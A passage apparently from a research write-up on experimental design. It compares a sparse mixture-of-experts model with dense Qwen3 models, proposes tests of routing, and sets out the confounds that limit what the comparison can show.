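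Researchers can then test the role of routing in the sparse model by training the router in one set of runs and by forcing the fine-tuned model, at test time, to use the experts the original model would have chosen. Neither test applies to a dense model, because it has no router.

Some differences will remain. No dense model can match both the total and active parameter counts of the sparse model, and Qwen3-14B is shallower and wider. Each expert also processed on average a sixteenth of the pre-training tokens, or about 2.3 trillion of the 36 trillion, whereas every weight in a dense layer processed all of them. The experiment can therefore show whether a finding on dense Qwen3 models holds for this sparse one, but attributing a difference to sparsity would require pre-training matched models from scratch.
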